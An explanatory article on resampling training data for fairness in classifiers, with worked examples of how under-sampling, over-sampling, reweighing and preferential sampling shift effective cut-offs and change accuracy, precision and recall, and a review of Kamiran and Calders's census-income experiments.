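# Resampling training data for fairness: its effect on classifier accuracy, precision and recall

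## What resampling changes, and how accuracy, precision and recall respond

In research on fairness in machine learning, resampling means changing how often particular records appear in a classifier's training data, with the aim of making its predictions treat groups of people more equally. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. It finds patterns in the training data, which consists of past cases with recorded outcomes, and applies those patterns to new cases.

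Training data can misrepresent a group in two ways. In under-representation bias, some people, often one group's successful members, are missing from the records more often than others. In label bias, the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group, or wrong in one direction, as when a recruiter habitually marked down capable women. A classifier trained on such records tends to reproduce the distortion. Resampling is meant to prevent this by dropping some records, duplicating others or creating new ones before training.

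Resampling is one of many ways to reduce bias by changing the training data. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers. Of these, 123 describe methods that change the training data, and the rest describe methods that alter the learning algorithm or adjust the finished predictions. Changing the data is convenient because any standard learning algorithm can then run as usual. But the altered data may no longer match the conditions in which the classifier will be used, which could make its predictions worse. Much of the effect on predictions follows from simple arithmetic.

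### Groups, cells and ways of resampling

Fairness researchers group people by a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, and compare how a classifier treats the groups. The favourable outcome is the label or prediction that benefits the person, such as being granted a loan. It is the positive class in most fairness experiments, though in medicine the positive class is usually the disease.

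Studies in this field often use the Adult data set, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It is a standard example because men and women in it have different base rates, meaning the share of each group with the high-income label. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women.

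Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past job applicants, and a recruiter rated each one suitable or unsuitable.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 400 | 600 | 33.3% |
| Women | 50 | 350 | 400 | 12.5% |
| All | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 25% |

Each combination of group and label is a group-outcome cell, so two groups and two labels make four cells. Resampling for fairness changes the sizes of these cells.

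The firm could resample its training data to give women the same base rate as men, one third. Under-sampling discards 250 of the 350 unsuitable women at random, leaving 50 suitable women out of 150. Over-sampling duplicates randomly chosen suitable women until there are 175 out of 525. The full data set, including men, has 750 records after under-sampling and 1,125 after over-sampling. SMOTE (the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, from 2002) adds synthetic records instead of copies. It takes a suitable woman, picks one of her nearest neighbours among the other suitable women, and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two.

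Weighting achieves the same proportions without adding or removing records. If an error on a suitable woman counts 3.5 times during training, the 50 suitable women carry as much weight as 175 would. Reweighing, the best-known fairness method of this kind, weights each combination of group and label so that the two are statistically independent in the weighted data.

Equal base rates are only one possible target of resampling. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, distinguish changing the ratio of one group to the other, changing the mix of labels within each group, and doing both. The first two changes affect a classifier quite differently.

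### The measures

Most classifiers produce a probability for each person and predict the positive class if it is above a cut-off, which is 0.5 by default. The table below shows possible results for a classifier applied to 1,000 new applicants with the same make-up as before, first with a cut-off of 0.5 and then with one of 0.25.

| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (suitable, predicted suitable) | 150 | 210 |
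| False positives (unsuitable, predicted suitable) | 50 | 140 |
| False negatives (suitable, predicted unsuitable) | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (unsuitable, predicted unsuitable) | 700 | 610 |
| **Accuracy** | 85% | 82% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 60% |
| **Recall** | 60% | 84% |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, which is (150 + 700) / 1,000 at the higher cut-off. Precision is the share of predicted positives who are positive, 150 out of 200. Recall is the share of real positives the classifier finds, 150 out of 250. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity".

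Accuracy is a weak measure of performance when one class is rare. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that if 1% of people have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as low-risk is 99% accurate. In the example above, a classifier that rejected all 1,000 applicants would have 75% accuracy and zero recall.

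Some programmes can serve only a fixed number of people. A training programme with 100 places, for example, would take the 100 people with the highest predicted probabilities instead of using a cut-off of 0.5. The natural measure is then precision at *k*, the proportion of the top *k* people who are actually positive.

Fairness measures compare such rates between groups. The parity gap, also called statistical parity difference or discrimination, is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The recall gap, also called equal opportunity difference, is the difference in recall. Splitting the invented predictions by sex shows how the two gaps can differ.

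| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Men predicted suitable | 168 of 600 (28%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Women predicted suitable | 32 of 400 (8%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| **Parity gap** | 20 points | 25 points |
| Suitable men found | 130 of 200 (65%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Suitable women found | 20 of 50 (40%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| **Recall gap** | 25 points | 10 points |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone narrowed the recall gap but widened the parity gap, so a report that a method "improved fairness" means little unless the reader knows which gap was measured.

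### Why resampling acts like a moved cut-off

The derivation needs odds instead of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with features *x* is positive have two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid x)}{P(\text{neg}\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{P(x\mid \text{pos})}{P(x\mid \text{neg})}\;\times\;\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}$$

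The first factor on the right is the evidence in the features, meaning how much more common such features are among positives than among negatives. The second is the ratio of positives to negatives in the data. Randomly dropping or duplicating positives or negatives changes only the second factor.

Resampling data from 25% positives to 50% changes the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:3 to 1:1, which triples the odds that a model learns for every person. An applicant whose true probability of being suitable is 0.4 has odds of 2:3. After balancing, the model puts the odds at 2:1, a probability of 0.67, and predicts "suitable". An applicant at 0.2 rises only to 0.43 and stays below the 0.5 cut-off. Tripled odds reach 1:1 when the original odds are 1:3, a probability of 0.25. Training on balanced data with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore gives the same decisions as training on the original data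 with a cut-off of 0.25.

The general rule comes from research on cost-sensitive learning, which deals with errors that are not equally expensive. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that, to make a learner which uses cut-off *p*₀ behave as though it used cut-off *p*\*, one should multiply the number of negative training examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

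With *p*\* = 0.25 and *p*₀ = 0.5, the factor is one third, so 250 of the 750 negatives remain and the data are balanced. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the best cut-off as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. A cut-off of 0.25 is therefore right when a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, and balancing the data implicitly makes that assumption.

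A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.3 are positive. If the original model is well calibrated, fewer than half of the people newly classified as positive when the cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.25 are in fact positive, because their probabilities lie between those two numbers. In the worked table, 150 people are added this way, and 60 of them, or 40%, are suitable. Recall rises because the classifier finds 60 more positives. Precision falls because a smaller share of the added people are positive than of those already above 0.5. Accuracy falls because the change corrects 60 errors and introduces 90. For a calibrated model, no cut-off gives higher accuracy than 0.5, so resampling that moves the effective cut-off in either direction lowers accuracy. Moving it upwards raises precision and lowers recall.

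The model ranks people in the same order as before but uses a different cutoff, so these changes don't mean it has become worse at telling suitable people from unsuitable ones.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Resampling for fairness changes the counts of positives and negatives differently in each group, so the argument applies to each group separately. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) includes a lemma that, within each group, the most accurate classifier predicts "positive" when a person's features are at least N times as common among the group's positives as among its negatives, where N is the group's ratio of negatives to positives. Among the 1,000 applicants, the ratio is 400 to 200 for men and 350 to 50 for women. The features must therefore be at least twice as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones for men, and seven times as common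 for women. Discarding 250 unsuitable women from the training data lowers the women's threshold to two as well.

The women's odds have risen by a factor of 3.5 and the men's have not changed, so the effective cut-off falls to about 0.22 for women and stays at 0.5 for men. The 0.25 column of the table gives a rough picture of the result. Men keep their 168 favourable predictions and women have 80, so the parity gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83.8% and precision from 75% to 68%, while recall rises from 60% to 67%. The recall gap has reversed, and the classifier now finds 76% of suitable women and 65% of suitable men.

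Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved a stronger version. They leave the features within each of the four cells unchanged and alter only the cells' shares of the data. They multiply the share of each group's positives by one minus the cut-off wanted for that group, multiply the share of its negatives by the cut-off itself, and then rescale. The most accurate classifier on the altered data is then also the most accurate on the original data among all classifiers whose gap is no larger, so resampling by cell can in principle achieve a given reduction in the gap with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They also proved that each further point of reduction loses more accuracy than the one before. Because this resampling works by shifting each group's cut-off, an obvious alternative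 is to leave the training data unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group.

Changing only a group's share of the training data, for instance by duplicating every woman's record once, does not change the ratio of positives to negatives within that group. A flexible model that has sex among its inputs should therefore make the same decisions as before. The change can help only if the model fits women badly because the data included too few of them, or if its inputs do not identify who is a woman. Where an organisation selects the top *k* people, multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not change who is selected, because the order of the list stays the same. Precision at *k* can change only if the adjustment differs between groups.

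### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument rests on assumptions, and each of them fails somewhere in practice.

The argument holds only if resampling depends on nothing but a record's cell. Elkan's version of this condition is that changing the number of negatives must not alter the distribution of examples among them. Random dropping and duplicating meet the condition on average. SMOTE does not, because it creates records that lie between real ones, which shifts the pattern of features within the cell. As expected, Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found in tests on five public data sets that a formula that undoes the change in odds repaired the probabilities after under-sampling but not after SMOTE. Methods that choose which records to drop, for instance by removing those near the decision boundary, also break the condition.

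Resampling can also change how a model ranks people, for better or worse, if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities or has too little data to estimate them. For example, a straight-line rule fitted to a curved pattern will make some errors, and resampling changes which errors count most in the fitting. A model that does not have the protected attribute as an input cannot apply a separate cut-off to each group. It can shift its decisions for a group only to the extent that other features, such as occupation, indicate who belongs to that group.

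Van den Goorbergh and colleagues compared resampling with moving the cut-off, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, of whom 20% had a malignant one. They fitted logistic regressions with three predictors to four-fifths of the patients, with the data either unchanged or balanced by under-sampling, over-sampling or SMOTE, and tested them on the remaining 674. Without resampling and with a cut-off of 0.5, recall was about 30% and specificity, the share of benign cases correctly classified, was 96%. Balancing raised recall to between 69% and 75% and lowered specificity to between 74% and 78%. Moving the cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, gave recall and specificity in the same ranges without resampling. These rates imply that, as expected, precision fell from about two thirds to somewhat under a half and accuracy fell from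 about 82% to about 75%.

The models' ability to rank patients barely changed. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen negative. Here the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale, across ten clinical data sets, 605,842 patients and model families from logistic regression to neural networks. Balancing to equal numbers lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It also made the predicted probabilities worse, as one would expect of a model that has learned inflated odds.

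The broadest evidence comes from *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review that includes its own benchmark. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the pairings of data set and learning algorithm when scored on the G-mean, which rewards a balance between recall on the two classes. On AUC, it did better in 49.7% of pairings. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the cut-off without resampling beat SMOTE even on the G-mean.

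Intharah and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. Moving the cut-off cannot produce this gain, because AUC measures ranking. The result still fits the assumption about flexibility, since the benchmark's four learners were relatively simple and later studies with stronger learners mostly find no such gain. A fairness experiment that uses a single decision tree may therefore show benefits or harms from resampling that would vanish with a better model.

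Elkan supplied the formula for resampling but was sceptical of the technique from the start. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class proportions alters only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees choose nearly the same splits whatever the proportions, although pruning can be very sensitive to them. Elkan advised training on the data as given and then accounting for misclassification costs when making decisions.

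These studies balanced classes rather than protected groups, so they bear on fairness only through the argument about separate cut-offs. If that argument is right, resampling should change how people in different groups rank against each other, but not how people rank within each group.

### Why a same-size random sample is the right control

Under-sampling changes the make-up of the training data and also shrinks it. Balancing the 1,000 applicants by label leaves 500 records, made up of the 250 suitable applicants and 250 of the rest. If a classifier trained on those 500 does worse than one trained on all 1,000, the cause may be the new proportions or the loss of half the data.

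Under-sampling can discard most of the training data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated a setting with 2,500 records and 1% positives, where balancing by under-sampling leaves about 50 records. One of the data sets of Andersen and colleagues covered 5,636 people with prediabetes, about 3% of whom died of cardiovascular disease. Under-sampling cut the AUC on this data set from 0.73 to 0.65, while random over-sampling, which balanced the classes without discarding anyone, left it at 0.73. Liu reports that on a data set with 70 negatives for every positive, under-sampling raised the average error of the predicted probabilities from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this largely to the tiny training set that remained. The inflated odds must have contributed too, because correcting for them repaired the probabilities after under-sampling.

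A control separates the effect of changing the make-up of the training data from the effect of shrinking it. The control is a random sample of the original data, the same size as the resampled set, with every record equally likely to be drawn. For the balanced set of 500 applicants, the control is 500 applicants drawn at random, about 125 of them suitable. Both sets have half as many records as the original data, so any difference between the classifiers trained on them is due to the make-up.

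Over-sampling also needs a control, but for a different reason. Balancing the applicants by duplication gives 1,500 records, of which 500 are repeats. The repeats add no information, and Andersen and colleagues note that a model trained repeatedly on identical cases may fit their quirks. A fair control is 1,500 records drawn at random *with* replacement from the original 1,000, so that it also contains repeats. The number of distinct records will differ, but this control is a much closer match than the original data. The class-mix experiments in *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) used a related method, under-sampling one or both classes to limit the number of training records.

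The name "Uniform Sampling" can be confusing because Kamiran and Calders gave it to one of their *fairness methods*. The method changes the proportions between group-outcome cells by setting a new size for each cell, then draws records with equal probability within each one. "Within-cell uniform sampling" is a clearer name. A reader who mistakes "uniform sampling" in a results table for the random control will attribute the fairness method's reduction in discrimination and loss of accuracy to random sampling.

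### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Resampling lowers accuracy by two points" can mean quite different things, depending on what the experimenters compared with what.

Comparing a classifier trained on the original data with one trained on resampled data shows what someone who already has the data gains or loses by resampling it, including any loss from having fewer records. Most published experiments make this comparison.

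Comparing a classifier trained on resampled data with one trained on a random sample of the same size isolates the effect of the training data's make-up. This comparison suits someone who has yet to collect data and must choose whom to include in a limited number of records, say 5,000. If resampling does damage only by discarding records, it can easily look harmful when compared with training on the full dataset but harmless in this comparison.

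The choice of test data can also reverse which cut-off appears more accurate. Suppose the recruiter wrongly rated 30 suitable women as unsuitable. In the worked table, the higher cut-off let through 12 women whom the records call unsuitable, and the lower one let through 42. Suppose that 5 of the 12 and 25 of the 42 were among the 30 misrated women. The higher cut-off is more accurate when predictions are scored against the recruiter's ratings (85% to 82%), but the lower one is more accurate when the same predictions are scored against true suitability (84% to 83%). An unbiased test set, whose labels and mix of groups reflect the population of interest, would show the lower cut-off to be an improvement, while a biased one would show a loss of accuracy.

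Standard practice is to test on biased data. Chen and colleagues, for example, shuffle each data set and set aside a random 30% for testing, so any distortion in the training records is also in the test records. That is often the only option, because nobody has better labels. But "accuracy" in such an experiment is agreement with the recorded labels, so when a method corrects for label bias, each corrected prediction counts as an error.

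Test records must stay out of the resampling for any of these comparisons to be valid. If experimenters duplicate records before splitting the data, copies of the same person's record end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier scores too well because it is tested on people it has already seen. Intharah and colleagues cite a re-examination of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, in which near-perfect scores fell sharply once the data were split before over-sampling. They estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting it.

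## The census income experiments of Kamiran and Calders

Much of the later work on resampling for fairness builds on methods that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed at Eindhoven University of Technology. Their article *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011, in print 2012) extends and compares ideas from three of their earlier conference papers. One motivating example is an employment bureau that wants to partly automate matching candidates to jobs, but whose records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. The task is to train a classifier on such records that has high accuracy and a small parity gap.

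Kamiran and Calders add two conditions. The classifier should not use the protected attribute when it makes a prediction, since the law may forbid that. It should also make about as many favourable predictions as there are favourable labels in the data, because a bank has only so much money to lend and a university has only so many places.

### Four ways to change ten records

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods on ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were accepted, so the parity gap is 80% minus 40%, or 40 points. To find out how far each group-outcome cell is from its fair size, they work out how many records it would hold if sex and outcome were statistically independent, and divide that by the number it does hold. This gives every record in the cell a weight:

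$$W(s,c)=\frac{|s|\times|c|}{|D|\times|s\cap c|}$$

Here |*s*| is the size of the group, |*c*| the number of records with the label, |*D*| the size of the data set and |*s* ∩ *c*| the number of records in the group that have the label. For accepted women the weight is (5 × 6) / (10 × 2) = 1.5.

| Cell | Records | Predicted chance of acceptance | Weight | Size after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
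| Accepted women | 2 | 76%, 93% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 2%, 2%, 40% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 69%, 89%, 98%, 98% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 30% | 2 | 2 |

Two of the four methods need predicted probabilities, which come from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class.

**Reweighing** attaches the weights to the records and changes nothing else. The two accepted women then count as three people, as do the four accepted men, and the weighted acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes. By the odds argument in the previous section, the weights should multiply women's odds of acceptance by 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 in a flexible model that knows each applicant's sex, so the effective cut-off for women falls from 0.5 to 0.31. For men the factor is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375, and the cut-off rises to 0.73. The same calculation for the Adult census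 data gives cut-offs of about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

**Within-cell uniform sampling** is for learning algorithms that cannot handle weights. It draws records at random, with replacement, from each cell until it has the number in the last column. The single rejected man appears twice, and the accepted men who are left out are determined at random.

**Preferential sampling** aims at the same four group sizes but picks borderline records to drop or duplicate. Kamiran and Calders reason that discrimination is most likely to have affected people near the decision boundary, whose cases could have been decided either way. A ranker, which is any classifier that scores each person, finds these records. Preferential sampling drops the rejected woman at 40% and the accepted man at 69%, and it duplicates the accepted woman at 76% and the rejected man at 30%. After each duplication, the record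 and its copy move to the bottom of the ranking, so any further copy comes from the next record in the ranking. Near the boundary, the women are now mostly accepted and the men mostly rejected.

Because this choice depends on more than a record's cell, preferential sampling has no exact equivalent in a moved cut-off.

**Massaging** changes labels instead of records. Kamiran and Calders introduced it in 2009 in *Classifying without discriminating*. It uses the ranker to pick the highest-scoring rejected women and the lowest-scoring accepted men, and swaps their labels in equal numbers. The number of swaps that brings the gap to zero is

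$$M=\text{gap}\times\frac{|\text{women}|\times|\text{men}|}{|D|}$$

which is 0.4 × 25 / 10 = 1 in the example. The woman at 40% becomes an accepted applicant and the man at 69% a rejected one. They are the same two people whose records preferential sampling deletes. Massaging is not resampling, and Kamiran and Calders themselves consider it intrusive because it rewrites what happened to people. It matters here because it was their strongest rival to preferential sampling.

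### The number of records stays the same

The new cell sizes in the table are 3, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to the original ten. This resampling preserves the total for any data set, because each new size is the group's size multiplied by the label's share of the data. The shares of the two labels sum to one, so each group keeps its original number of records. The number of positives does not change either.

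Every cell also grows or shrinks by the same number of records, the *M* of massaging. The census data cover 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the parity gap in recorded incomes is 19.45 percentage points, so *M* is about 2,105. Resampling removes 2,105 high-income men and 2,105 low-income women, and adds as many low-income men and high-income women. There were only about 1,800 high-income women, so their number more than doubles. Preferential sampling copies each of these women at least once, so its choice of records makes little difference in that cell. It makes more difference in the cells that shrink, where the method discards the lowest-scoring fifth of high-income men and the highest-scoring 15% or so of low-income women.

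The methods keep the training set the same size, so a loss of accuracy relative to a classifier trained on the original data cannot come from having fewer records. Reweighing also keeps every distinct record, but the sampling methods do not. Drawing with replacement from a large cell leaves out about 37% of its records even if the cell's size does not change. Within-cell uniform sampling therefore trains on fewer than two thirds of the distinct census records, while preferential sampling keeps over 90% of them. Kamiran and Calders did not train on a plain random draw with replacement, which would have shown how much the loss of distinct records matters.

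### How much accuracy a smaller gap must cost

Before running experiments, Kamiran and Calders worked out the least accuracy a classifier must lose to reduce the gap by a given amount. They began with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label and therefore the whole gap in the labels.

Suppose such a classifier has to reduce the gap. It can reject a man with a high income or accept a woman with a low one, and each of these changes is one error. An extra acceptance raises the women's rate by one part in 16,192, while an extra rejection lowers the men's rate by only one part in 32,650. If the total number of favourable predictions is free to change, the cheapest way is to change predictions only in the smaller group. Closing a gap of 19.45 points then takes 3,149 wrongly accepted women, or 6.4% of all records. If the total has to stay the same, every extra acceptance needs a matching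 rejection. This takes *M* = 2,105 of each, or 8.6% of all records. In general,

$$\text{accuracy lost}=2\times\frac{|\text{women}|}{|D|}\times\frac{|\text{men}|}{|D|}\times\text{gap removed}$$

for a fixed total, and the share of the smaller group replaces the first three factors if the total can change. The loss is proportional to the gap removed in both cases. With a fixed total it is 0.44 points of accuracy per point of gap on the census data, and it can never be more than half a point, which is the value for two groups of equal size.

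Real classifiers make mistakes, so changing their predictions reduces accuracy less than changing those of a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier is right with probability *a*, and someone changes some of its predictions at random within each group. Each change turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability *a* and a wrong answer into a right one with probability 1 − *a*, so it adds 2*a* − 1 errors on average. Kamiran and Calders's theorem for imperfect classifiers multiplies the formula above by 2*a* − 1. For a classifier that is 86% accurate, each change adds 0.72 errors on average, compared with one error for a perfect classifier.

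If the classifier also produces scores, changing predictions at random loses more accuracy than necessary. Changing the prediction for someone with a predicted probability of 0.55 barely reduces accuracy on average, because the prediction was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Kamiran and Calders compared random changes with a separate cut-off for each group on the census data, using a decision tree, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training records. With all three, separate cut-offs lost considerably less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap. Kamiran and Calders did not derive the shape of the trade-off curve for separate cut-offs, but expected it to start almost flat and steepen as the changes reach people about whom the classifier is more certain, in line with the later proof by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban.

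### The results on the census data

The main experiment used all 48,842 records of the Adult data. Kamiran and Calders combined five treatments of the training data with five classifiers. The treatments were reweighing, within-cell uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with each of two rankers. The classifiers were a decision tree, naive Bayes, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with one, three or seven neighbours. They left all settings at the software's defaults.

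Kamiran and Calders used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and trains ten times, each time on nine parts, and tests on the remaining one. They applied their fairness methods only to the nine training parts and measured accuracy against the original recorded labels. They argue that any other standard would require guessing which labels are wrong.

Deleting the sex column did not narrow the decision tree's gap, which was 16.48 points with the column and 16.65 without it. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the banks that once refused to lend in particular neighbourhoods. It occurs because other features act as proxies for the missing one. In these data, one column records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

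In a run where the tree could use a person's sex at prediction time, preferential sampling reduced its gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. The loss of 1.75 points is about 855 more wrong predictions, far more than chance would produce with nearly 49,000 test cases. By Kamiran and Calders's figures, a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is already 76.3% accurate, so the tree lost about a sixth of its advantage over that rule, or slightly more. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013) reports a similar result for a tree that could not use sex at prediction time. Its gap fell from 16.65 to 3.32 points and its accuracy from 86.01% to 84.44%, a loss of 1.57 points. Both publications oddly give exactly 3.32 for the treated tree, and one of the figures may belong to the other run, but the loss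 of accuracy is similar either way.

The theorem for random changes gives a larger loss. The tree removed 13.16 points of the gap, so with a fixed number of favourable predictions the formula gives

$$(2\times0.8605-1)\times0.443\times13.16\approx4.2\text{ points}$$

and 3.1 points if the number could change. The observed loss was about 40% of the higher figure.

The difference comes from which predictions changed. Narrowing the gap by 13.16 points while keeping the total number of positive predictions fixed means changing at least 5.8% of all predictions. If the treated tree changed about that many, a loss of 1.75 points implies that the original prediction had been right in roughly 65% of the changed cases, against 86% over the whole data set. The changed predictions were mostly for people who were hard to classify. Preferential sampling encourages this directly, since it removes and copies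 the records closest to the boundary. Reweighing has some of the same effect without a ranker, because moving a cut-off changes only the predictions between the old cut-off and the new one.

The gap came closest to zero with the nearest-neighbour classifier with seven neighbours, where preferential sampling reduced it from 17.93 to 0.11 points. Across the 25 combinations, preferential sampling and massaging best combined high accuracy with a small gap. Reweighing and within-cell uniform sampling did somewhat worse, although reweighing kept accuracy high.

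The treatments had more effect on unstable classifiers, whose predictions change easily when a few training records change. To test this, Kamiran and Calders applied massaging to a nearest-neighbour classifier and raised the number of neighbours from 1 to 19, which makes it steadily more stable. Accuracy and the remaining gap both rose, because averaging over many neighbours smooths away the changed labels along with other noise. The headline result comes from a single decision tree, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

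### The Dutch census and the crime data

Kamiran and Calders repeated the experiments on two other data sets. The 2001 Dutch census data had 60,420 records after they removed minors, people with unknown professions and some middle-level professions. The task was to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, with sex as the protected attribute. Leaving out those middle-level professions presumably makes the two classes easier to separate.

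Each record in the other data set describes one of 1,994 communities in the United States, and the task was to predict which have a high rate of violent crime. Kamiran and Calders divided the communities into two groups by whether the data set's measure of the Black share of the population exceeded 0.06.

The gaps were much larger than in the income data. A decision tree trained on the untreated records had a gap of 34.91 points on the Dutch data and 40.14 on the crime data. Removing the protected attribute nearly halved the Dutch gap, to 17.92 points, but only reduced the crime gap to 38.07, so the strength of the redlining effect depends heavily on the other columns in a data set.

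Kamiran and Calders report that their methods reduced both gaps considerably "at the cost of only very little accuracy". Random changes lower accuracy in proportion to the gap, so a small loss here would be more impressive than on the income data. But the claim is harder to check, because they show the accuracies only as points on a chart, with no figures to compare with the theorem.

### Precision and recall

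Kamiran and Calders report accuracy and the parity gap for every combination, but not precision or recall. They also do not report how many people each classifier predicts to have a high income, although their second condition concerns that number. A reader cannot tell whether the 855 additional errors were women wrongly predicted to earn more than $50,000 or high-earning men whom the classifier missed.

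Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, argued that comparisons of fairness can also be misleading without the rate of favourable predictions. A classifier that makes very few favourable predictions must have a small parity gap, and so must one that accepts nearly everyone. Žliobaitė therefore divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the classifier's rate of favourable predictions, which would occur if it accepted every man before any woman. In the half of the census data that Žliobaitė held back for testing, the recorded labels had a gap of 19.9 points, and a decision tree without sex among its inputs had a gap of 17.9. But the tree predicted a high income for only 19.6% of people, against the 24.7% who had one, and its gap was 61.8% of the possible maximum, compared with 54.4% for the labels. By this measure, the untreated tree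 made the disparity worse. The same may well be true of Kamiran and Calders's tree, whose starting gap of 16.48 points was also below the 19.45 in their data.

Precision and recall can also be calculated from Žliobaitė's figures. The sum of the predicted positives and the actual positives counts every true positive twice and every error once, so subtracting the error rate and halving the result gives the true positives as a share of all people. For the untreated tree this is (19.6 + 24.7 − 15.0) / 2 = 14.65%, so precision is 14.65 / 19.6 and recall is 14.65 / 24.7. The table shows the same calculation for all three classifiers, before and after massaging, with sex left out of the inputs.

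| | Predicted positive | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, untreated | 19.6% | 85.0% | 75% | 59% | 17.9 |
| Decision tree, massaged | 22.9% | 83.5% | 68% | 63% | 6.1 |
| Logistic regression, untreated | 20.1% | 84.9% | 74% | 60% | 17.6 |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1% | 83.5% | 69% | 61% | 6.9 |
| Naive Bayes, untreated | 14.4% | 81.4% | 71% | 41% | 10.9 |
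| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4% | 81.5% | 70% | 44% | 6.8 |

The decision tree lost only 1.5 points of accuracy, but it lost about seven points of precision and gained nearly four points of recall. Lowering the classification cut-off produces the same pattern. Naive Bayes had predicted far fewer high earners than there were, and the extra positive predictions it made after massaging did not reduce its accuracy.

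These figures are for massaging, and resampling may not produce the same balance. Reweighing lowers the effective cut-off for women and raises it for men. Because about 85% of the high earners in the census data are men, overall recall could fall even as women's recall improves if the men's cut-off rises as far as the odds argument implies. Determining whether it does fall would require a count of positive predictions.

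In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) scored Kamiran and Calders's weighted resampling on precision and recall as well as accuracy. They trained logistic regression on 70% of the Adult census data and tested it on the rest, then did the same with records of criminal defendants and of German credit applicants. On the census data, methods that aim at equal rates of favourable predictions, including weighted resampling, lost much more accuracy than methods that aim at equal error rates. Islam and colleagues suggest that the untreated model was already close to equal error rates but far from equal favourable rates, so the decision boundary had further to move. They saw no such difference on the other two data sets. They found the effects on precision and recall harder to interpret than those on accuracy, because standard classifiers do not optimise for precision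 or recall.

Their comparison also indirectly supports the theorem about random changes. Three of the methods they tested adjust the finished predictions without using a person's other features, and one of these changes predictions for randomly selected people. The three methods were on average 2% to 5% less accurate than methods that aim at the same kind of fairness but change the data or the training.

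### Is it worth choosing the borderline records?

Preferential sampling requires an extra model to rank the records, and it distorts the data more than plain random sampling does. Kamiran and Calders found that its benefits justified these drawbacks, but later comparisons have given less clear results.

In *Optimising fairness through parametrised data sampling*, González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2021) compared it with random under-sampling, random over-sampling and SMOTE, each applied within the cells. They also varied the amount of resampling, from leaving the two groups' base rates unchanged, through giving both groups the average of the two rates, to swapping the rates. They repeated each setting 50 times, testing on a new random tenth of the data each time. On the census data, all four methods lost about the same amount of accuracy for a given improvement in fairness. This suggests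 that how far the base rates move matters more than which records are added or removed.

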